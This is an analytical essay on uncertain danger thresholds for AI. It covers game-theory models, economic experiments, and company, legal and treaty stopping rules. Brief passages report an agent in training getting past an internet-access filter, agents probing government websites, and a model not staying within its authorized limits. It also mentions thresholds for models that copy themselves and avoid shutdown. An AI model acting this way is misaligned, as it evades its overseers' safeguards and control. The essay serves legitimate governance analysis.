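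In his example, 20 countries must together cut 600 units, or 30 each. If the other 19 do their share, the last country could save about 421 by cutting only the one unit that pays for itself, but it would then cause the catastrophe. It therefore does its share if the catastrophe would cost it at least that much. In this case, a treaty needs no penalties and only has to set each country's share. The treaty is still useful because a country that expects the others to fall short has no reason to make large cuts alone.

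Suppose instead that the threshold lies somewhere between 590 and 610. To remove all risk, each country must cut 30.5 units. A country that cuts slightly less saves 29.5 and raises the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points for each unit it leaves uncut, so it cuts the full 30.5 only if the loss from catastrophe is at least 590. The table, calculated from Barrett's formulas, compares this minimum loss with the one at which the countries would remove all risk if they decided together.

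| Where the threshold lies | Loss per country that justifies removing all risk together | Loss at which each country does its share unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 600 | 50 | 421 |
| 590 to 610 | 55 | 590 |
| 500 to 700 | 150 | 6,800 |

Barrett's own table gives different figures for uncertain thresholds. For example, it lists 8,703 as the last figure for the narrow range, which does not follow from his formula for a country's best reply. Either way, as uncertainty grows, the loss must be much larger before the countries will do separately what they would all prefer to do together.

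Uncertainty about the size of the loss has no such effect in his model, because countries respond to the average loss. For AI, this suggests that rivals could disagree with their own experts about how bad a disaster would be and still hold back, if they knew the threshold that would trigger it.

### When the probabilities are unknown too

*The effect of environmental uncertainty on the tragedy of the commons* (Aflaki, 2013) models people who share a resource that deteriorates if they overuse it. According to Diekert, greater uncertainty about the safe amount leads them to use more, as in Barrett's model, but greater ambiguity can have the opposite effect. Aflaki's 2010 working paper derives this second result for people averse to ambiguity.

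The two results are compatible. In the AI example, widening the range from 4–6 to 0–10 adds high possible thresholds as well as low ones, and the race ceiling rises from 4 to 5.33. Suppose instead that one expert gives a range of 0–10 and another gives 0–6. If both states plan for the worse range, 0–6, the ceiling falls to 2.67. Ambiguity therefore restrains rivals only if they respond pessimistically. A government that used its experts' disagreement to justify believing the more convenient estimate would go further.

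### Holding a level that has proved safe

In Barrett's model, countries choose once and must make costly cuts to avoid catastrophe. AI rivals could avoid it by going no further, so their situation is closer to Diekert's model of a reservoir with several users. The users share equally the amount of water they know to be safe, and each can take more at the risk of spoiling the reservoir for everyone.

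Diekert finds that the same situation can have both a cautious and a destructive equilibrium. In the cautious one, the users keep to the safe amount, or increase their use once and stay at the new level if it does no harm. In the destructive one, they all take as much as they can immediately, because a user who expects the others to empty the reservoir can't preserve any of it by holding back.

Even cautious users usually explore more than is best for the group, because each keeps the extra water it takes this year but bears only part of the loss if the reservoir fails. Each user also ignores the benefit to the others, who can use the larger amount in later years if it proves safe. This could in principle lead users to explore too little, but in Diekert's worked example they always explore too much.

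The table applies that example to a threshold between 0 and 10. Future benefits lose a fifth of their value each year, and the users do not yet know of any safe amount. A single user explores exactly as much as is best for a group of any size.

| Users | Total amount they try | Risk of crossing | Safe amount at which they would stop exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 42% | 3.8 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 50% | 4.3 |
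| 5 | 7.5 | 75% | 5.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 6.4 |

If two users reach 5 without harm, they can both stay there, and staying is now also best for the group. Taking the risk was a mistake, but going back would not undo it. Ten users who start with no known safe level have no cautious equilibrium. They would need to know that a level of at least 2 was safe. If they knew the threshold, they could stay at it as long as it was above about 2.9.

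Diekert concludes that the sharp division between known and unknown thresholds disappears when people decide repeatedly. A safe level benefits its users every year, so they have a reason to protect it even if they don't know how far away the danger is. The cautious equilibrium can also hold when users distrust each other considerably. In one version with ten users, holding back is worthwhile over a wide range of safe levels even if each user thinks there is a 50 percent chance that all the others will take as much as they can.

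This is the most encouraging theoretical result for AI rivals, since a level of AI capability that has caused no disaster is also worth protecting. But the users in Diekert's model gain nothing from having more water than their neighbors, whereas states that value a lead in AI will explore further before they are willing to stop.

### Laboratory tests of the dividing line

Experiments have tested these predictions with small sums of money. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that fear of crossing a known threshold made cooperation "virtually assured", even when players did not know how much they would lose by crossing it. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the threshold was.

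Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014) examines how much uncertainty this takes. In the experiment, 500 students played in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each, and every chip contributed paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost €15. Players first announced a non-binding target for the group and a non-binding personal pledge, then contributed once.

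In theory, a player should contribute an expensive chip only if the range of possible thresholds is narrow enough. Holding back one such chip saves €0.95. If the threshold may lie anywhere in a range r chips wide, holding it back also adds 1/r to the chance of losing €15, which is an expected loss of €15/r. That loss is at least €0.95 only if r is no more than about 15.8.

| Threshold in chips | Groups out of ten certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
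|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

Behavior changed where the theory predicted. When the threshold range was 145 to 155, the six groups that were not certain to avoid the loss still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding it. When the range was 140 to 160, every group failed. The last column suggests that uncertainty also weakens promises, because players have more to gain by persuading others to contribute and then contributing less themselves.

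The dividing line depends on the size of the loss. If the loss had been €60 instead of €15, players should have cooperated at any range up to about 63 chips, which covers all but the widest range in the table. The experiment therefore does not show that states must know a threshold to within a few percent.

### Repeated play

In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) let players see and respond to what others did. They put 240 people in groups of six and gave each person $40. Each player could contribute $0, $2 or $4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, everyone in the group lost 90 percent of their remaining money. Some groups received an unexpected warning in round 6 that narrowed the range of possible thresholds.

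| What the group knew about the threshold | Average total contribution | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–156 halfway | $109 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–132 halfway | $124 | 61% |

Uncertainty reduced cooperation again, but much less than in the chip game. Groups that faced the full range throughout gave $101, compared with the roughly $11 predicted for self-interested players. Repetition probably helped, since players could see whether others were keeping their pledges. But the chances of success in the two experiments are hard to compare, because every dollar adds some safety when the range starts at zero, whereas the first 100 chips added none in the 100-to-200 chip game.

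The narrower warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. Its effect on the chance of success was not statistically significant, perhaps because there were only ten groups of each kind. Only two of the ten groups with the narrower warning gave the $132 that would have removed all risk, though it would have taken a group that gave $120 just $2 more per person over the whole game. A better estimate of the AI threshold might likewise lead rivals to aim for the middle of its range rather than the safe bottom end.

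### Beliefs about the other players

Bochet, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues (2013), in *Collective Dangerous Behavior*, found that players mostly ended up in a dangerous equilibrium even though a cautious one was available. This happened even when everyone in the group disliked risk. Pessimism about what others would claim was an important cause. In the published version, *Collective risk-taking in the commons* (2019), players divide a resource that has two possible thresholds.

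A version of the AI example shows why a state's expectations about its rival matter. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be at 4 or at 7, and each state must choose without seeing the other's choice. If both stop just below 4, each gets 4 with no risk. If both go almost to 7, each has an expected payoff of 1.5. A state that stops while its rival goes on expects −1.5, and one that goes on alone expects 3. Each state should stop only if it thinks the chance of its rival going on is below 25 percent. Two cautious governments could therefore both go on, with a 50 percent risk of disaster, because neither trusts the other to stop.

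Diekert points out that the 2013 manuscript does not make clear whether players could communicate. If they could not, its results may reflect uncertainty about other people more than uncertainty about thresholds.

*Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk and uncertainty* (Rocha, Schill and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment in which 256 fishers from four communities on Colombia's Caribbean coast played a fishing game in groups of four and could communicate. After six ordinary rounds, some groups were told about a climate event that would slow the recovery of the fish stock. Depending on the group, the event was certain, had a 50 percent chance, or had a chance somewhere between 10 and 90 percent. All three kinds of group fished less than a comparison group without the event, and those with the 50 percent chance cut back most. Groups that reached agreements were better at keeping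 the stock above the threshold.

Rocha and colleagues conclude that telling people about uncertain thresholds may matter more than locating them precisely. Their evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The experiment did not test Barrett's prediction, because the fishers were unsure whether the climate event would happen, not where the threshold lay. The differences in their measure of cooperation were also not statistically significant. The result still suggests that people who make their living from a resource, and can talk about it, do not rush to destroy it when they hear of a possible threshold.

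In *Threshold ambiguity and sustainable resource management*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024) had 360 participants in 90 groups manage a shared resource, and varied what they knew about its threshold. Groups that knew only that a threshold existed cooperated about as well as groups that knew a range for it. This fits the chip game, where narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 did not save any group. A range may have to be quite narrow to change behavior.

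Other evidence mostly suggests that uncertainty reduces cooperation. *Environmental uncertainty in commons dilemmas* (Mantilla) reviews experiments on shared resources, and in most of them uncertainty made outcomes less efficient. In a newer game, reported in *Appropriation behaviour predicted by environmental uncertainty* (Spencer, Bonfrisco and Russell, 2025), the resource lasted longer when players knew how much there was. It is less clear whether ambiguity is worse than known odds. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* cites some studies in which groups do better with known odds and others that find no significant difference.

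### From €15 to the fate of a country

A €15 loss in a game doesn't show how a government would act if its citizens' lives were at stake. In theory, a large enough loss makes rivals careful despite their uncertainty, just as an L of 20 lowers the race ceiling to 0. The games support this reasoning, because players responded to the ratio between the loss and what they could gain by taking a risk, but the games provide no estimate of that ratio for states.

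The games also leave out disagreement about the threshold itself, which is central to AI. The experimenters told every player that a threshold existed and gave them all the same information about it. Governments may disagree about whether a threshold exists and where it might be, and a state that doubts the danger has no reason to hold back out of fear. Two or three leading states should find it easier to coordinate than ten students, but one state could cross the threshold for everyone, whereas a single player in the chip game could usually only make failure more likely.

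If rivals are too unsure where the threshold lies for it to deter them, they can attach a penalty to a level both can observe. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of the Montreal Protocol, which used trade restrictions to protect the ozone layer. Suppose the two states with L = 4 have safely reached level 3 and one of them stops. The other can raise its expected payoff from 3 to about 3.9 by continuing to 4.75. A one-unit penalty would remove that gain if the state was sure the penalty would be imposed.

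## Stopping rules in company policies, laws and draft treaties

A penalty for passing a level works only if both sides agree on what the level is and who decides that a developer has reached it. Companies and governments have begun to write such rules, which differ in what they measure, where they set the limit, how much buffer they leave below it and who can override them.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

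In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) published a policy that sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. The company promised to pause training if a model came close to a level for which the company had no safeguards ready. A model would reach level 3, for example, if it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophic attack or succeeded at half of a set of tasks that test whether an AI can copy itself and survive without human help.

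Anthropic used effective compute to measure the distance to a level. Effective compute is roughly the computing power a model of the same capability would have needed without improvements in training methods. Anthropic planned to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It designed the tests to trigger early, aiming for a sixfold safety buffer, "larger than our 4x evaluation interval".

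Suppose the dangerous level is 60 units of effective compute, so the tests should trigger at 10. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model just below 10 units, finds nothing, and tests again just below 40. The second test triggers, but the fourfold increase in effective compute between tests has reduced the buffer from a factor of 6 to about 1.5.

The remaining factor of 1.5 has to cover every other error and delay. If a test were less sensitive than planned and triggered only at 16 units, the next test might not come until 64, after the model had passed the level. A training run that used 40 units in two months would reach 60 a month later at the same rate, so Anthropic would have only a month to finish the tests and decide.

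If a test triggered and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause and check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it could write new tests and continue once its board approved the change. Otherwise it would stay paused until the safeguards were ready. If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down access to it and consider deleting it. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

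Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of the company's governing bodies. Anthropic also reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe.

These levels were not estimates of the danger threshold. Anthropic's early guess at level 4 included a model that could copy itself and avoid shutdown indefinitely, though people could still stop it with a focused effort. Development could resume once the safeguards were in place, so the policy was closer to pacing than to a permanent stop.

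Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of testing was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". The company instead required a case that each model was far enough from the next threshold, with informal estimates of how further progress would affect the model's abilities. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to improve the tests.

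Nuclear regulators respond to the same kind of ignorance by keeping a fixed margin for unidentified errors. Anthropic could reply that regulators can check their models against critical experiments, whereas its own factor of six was little more than a guess. But without a number for the buffer, outsiders cannot tell whether it is too small.

### The end of the pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, removed that commitment.

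Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: capability levels had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it had expected, there was little political support in Washington for safety rules, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The first problem arose in biology, where Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests. The company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies also gave ambiguous results, and by the time they ended, more powerful models were available.

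Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is the problem of a rival that does not stop. The policy now contains two promises to delay development, both of which depend on what competitors do:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
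- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other situations, but it does not promise to. Neither of its promises applies when it knows too little about its rivals, so better monitoring between companies could bring a promise into effect and restrain development.

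A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts if AI progress is running, or is about to run, at twice the pace expected without significant help from AI, provided that automation is a plausible cause and further acceleration looks likely. METR estimates that Anthropic's recent progress was 1.5 to 2.8 times as fast as before, a range that includes values below and above the twofold threshold. METR's measure is not identical to the one in the threshold, but the range shows how hard it may be to tell when a company has crossed the threshold.

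There is also no stated buffer below the threshold. A stronger feedback loop takes time to show up in progress, so the multiplication factor could be well above 0.5 by the time anyone observes a doubling.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether its precautions are adequate. The board and the trust must also approve going ahead if the case for it depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

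Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals that it does not treat as binding. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed one goal in October 2026, nearly three months early, by building an automated system that looks for ways around the company's safeguards against biological weapons.

Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old pledge was weaker than many people believed. From its second version, the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The pledge also gave the company a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because that would trigger expensive measures or a pause. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company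 would not keep.

They still see a loss, because breaking the pledge would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, while a report that admits to high risk and justifies going ahead will probably draw less. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and some may now weaken theirs without adding the new reports.

### How OpenAI stopped in 2026

OpenAI also uses capability levels, and twice in 2026 it acted before it was sure a model had reached one. In February, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to the model's system card. On August 7, it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra would reach the higher "Critical" level, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, Reuters reported.

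OpenAI's larger training pauses came after incidents. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, the company announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. On September 20, an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

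OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to a rule based on a warning sign. The company had planned to release the model to the public in October, but in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorized limits, according to a Reuters account of a Wall Street Journal report. The decision came before public release but after the model had been trained, so it would have been too late if the danger lay in training.

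OpenAI's levels trigger safeguards, as Anthropic's did, and the company did not halt when a model reached one. On September 1 it declared GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing the model, with the full hacking abilities reserved for a small group of testers.

These decisions show that a leading company can interrupt expensive training at short notice. They are weaker evidence that it would stop before a permanent loss of control. The two training pauses were responses to incidents that people survived and could investigate, which might not be possible the first time an AI crosses the danger threshold.

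### Amodei's proposals

In September, Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" called for embedded evaluators, for democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and for coordination with China while keeping export controls. Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to the Indian news agency ANI. According to ETV Bharat, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's delay of a model over safety concerns. President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported.

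*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI improves itself, and pace frontier development. Regulators could block a model's release, internal use or training if they judged the risk unacceptable, according to *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff* (Mathur). This would take the final decision away from the developer. The law would not settle how much risk is unacceptable, so the regulator would still have to choose a limit and a safety buffer below it.

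Anthropic has begun to act on the proposals voluntarily. It moved the start of training for its next model from November to January and assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Mathur reports that no incident or suspected incident prompted the delay, which sets it apart from OpenAI's training pauses. Amodei may extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The company has not said what test result would satisfy it, so outsiders cannot check whether it starts training too early.

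In Gan's calibration, six weeks of safety research at full pace would lower the hazard by only about 11 percent. Six weeks matters more to a competitive lead because, by Mathur's estimate, the leading American companies are only a few months apart and Chinese models are six to 12 months behind.

The cost to Anthropic is hard to judge. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models, and that Amodei called the delays costly. But its shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). If investors keep rewarding restraint, other companies will find it easier to follow, although one day's trading is little evidence that investors will do so.

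Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, and the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The wait matters more the faster one model leads to the next. In Burtsev's model with a reproduction number of 1.5, adding 14 days to a six-month cycle lengthens the minimum doubling time from ten months to about 11 months, while adding them to a one-month cycle lengthens it from about seven weeks to 11 weeks. The rule doesn't slow research that uses older models.

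Amodei writes that if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". He doesn't say what evidence would convince the company. His promise leaves the measurement, the threshold and the decision to stop to Anthropic's judgment.

### The White House accord and existing laws

The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence commits its six signatories to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord does not provide a stopping rule, though an auditor could check whether a company followed its own. According to Scripps News, Amodei's proposed law would go further by requiring outside testing and covering models that companies use only internally.

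According to Anthropic, laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice have started to require developers to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. This requirement makes a company's rule public, but does not itself set a capability level at which development must stop. If each company can choose its own level, others may also weaken their published rules when one changes its policy.

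### A treaty cap on training compute

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

Scher and colleagues set the cap slightly below the training scale of many near-frontier models, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ operations) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴). They did not derive it from an estimate of the danger threshold because, they say, nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous. They chose a low cap because they say one set too high would do far more harm than one set too low.

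People have already used models of that size without losing control. A new model at the cap, trained with the same methods, should therefore be weaker than models that have proved tolerable so far. The treaty would also let people keep using current, safe AI. A state already safely above its stopping level has the same reason to stay there.

The margin shrinks as methods improve, because the treaty counts only the operations that chips perform, whereas Anthropic's effective compute also included better algorithms. The table shows how quickly a training run at the cap would catch up with DeepSeek-R1. The two higher rates of improvement are estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and the lowest illustrates what strict limits on research might achieve.

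| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Time to match DeepSeek-R1 at the cap | Equivalent size of a capped run after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 7 months | 10²⁹ |
| 3-fold | 15 months | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 1.2-fold | 7.6 years | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

At the middle rate, a fourfold buffer lasts little more than a year, but Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades. They accept that models trained at the cap will become more capable, perhaps much more capable, before any treaty takes effect. Most of the long-term buffer therefore depends on the treaty's restrictions on research, which are harder to verify than the cap.

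The parties could instead lower the cap as methods improve, since the draft allows them to change it. If efficiency tripled each year, they would have to cut the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²² after about four years. Anyone may keep 16 H100-class chips outside monitored facilities. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, together they would need two years to reach 10²⁴ but only about a week to reach 10²². The limit on unmonitored chips would therefore have to fall along with the cap.

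An executive council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. No company could raise the cap by itself, but the two governments could raise it together. The cap is therefore better protected against a single reckless developer than against both governments wanting to continue development.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments lack the political will for such a treaty today. An earlier research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), proposes that governments first build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt AI development on demand. Governments that disagree about where to stop could still build it together. It would also shorten the time between deciding to halt and the halt taking effect, so they could use a smaller buffer.
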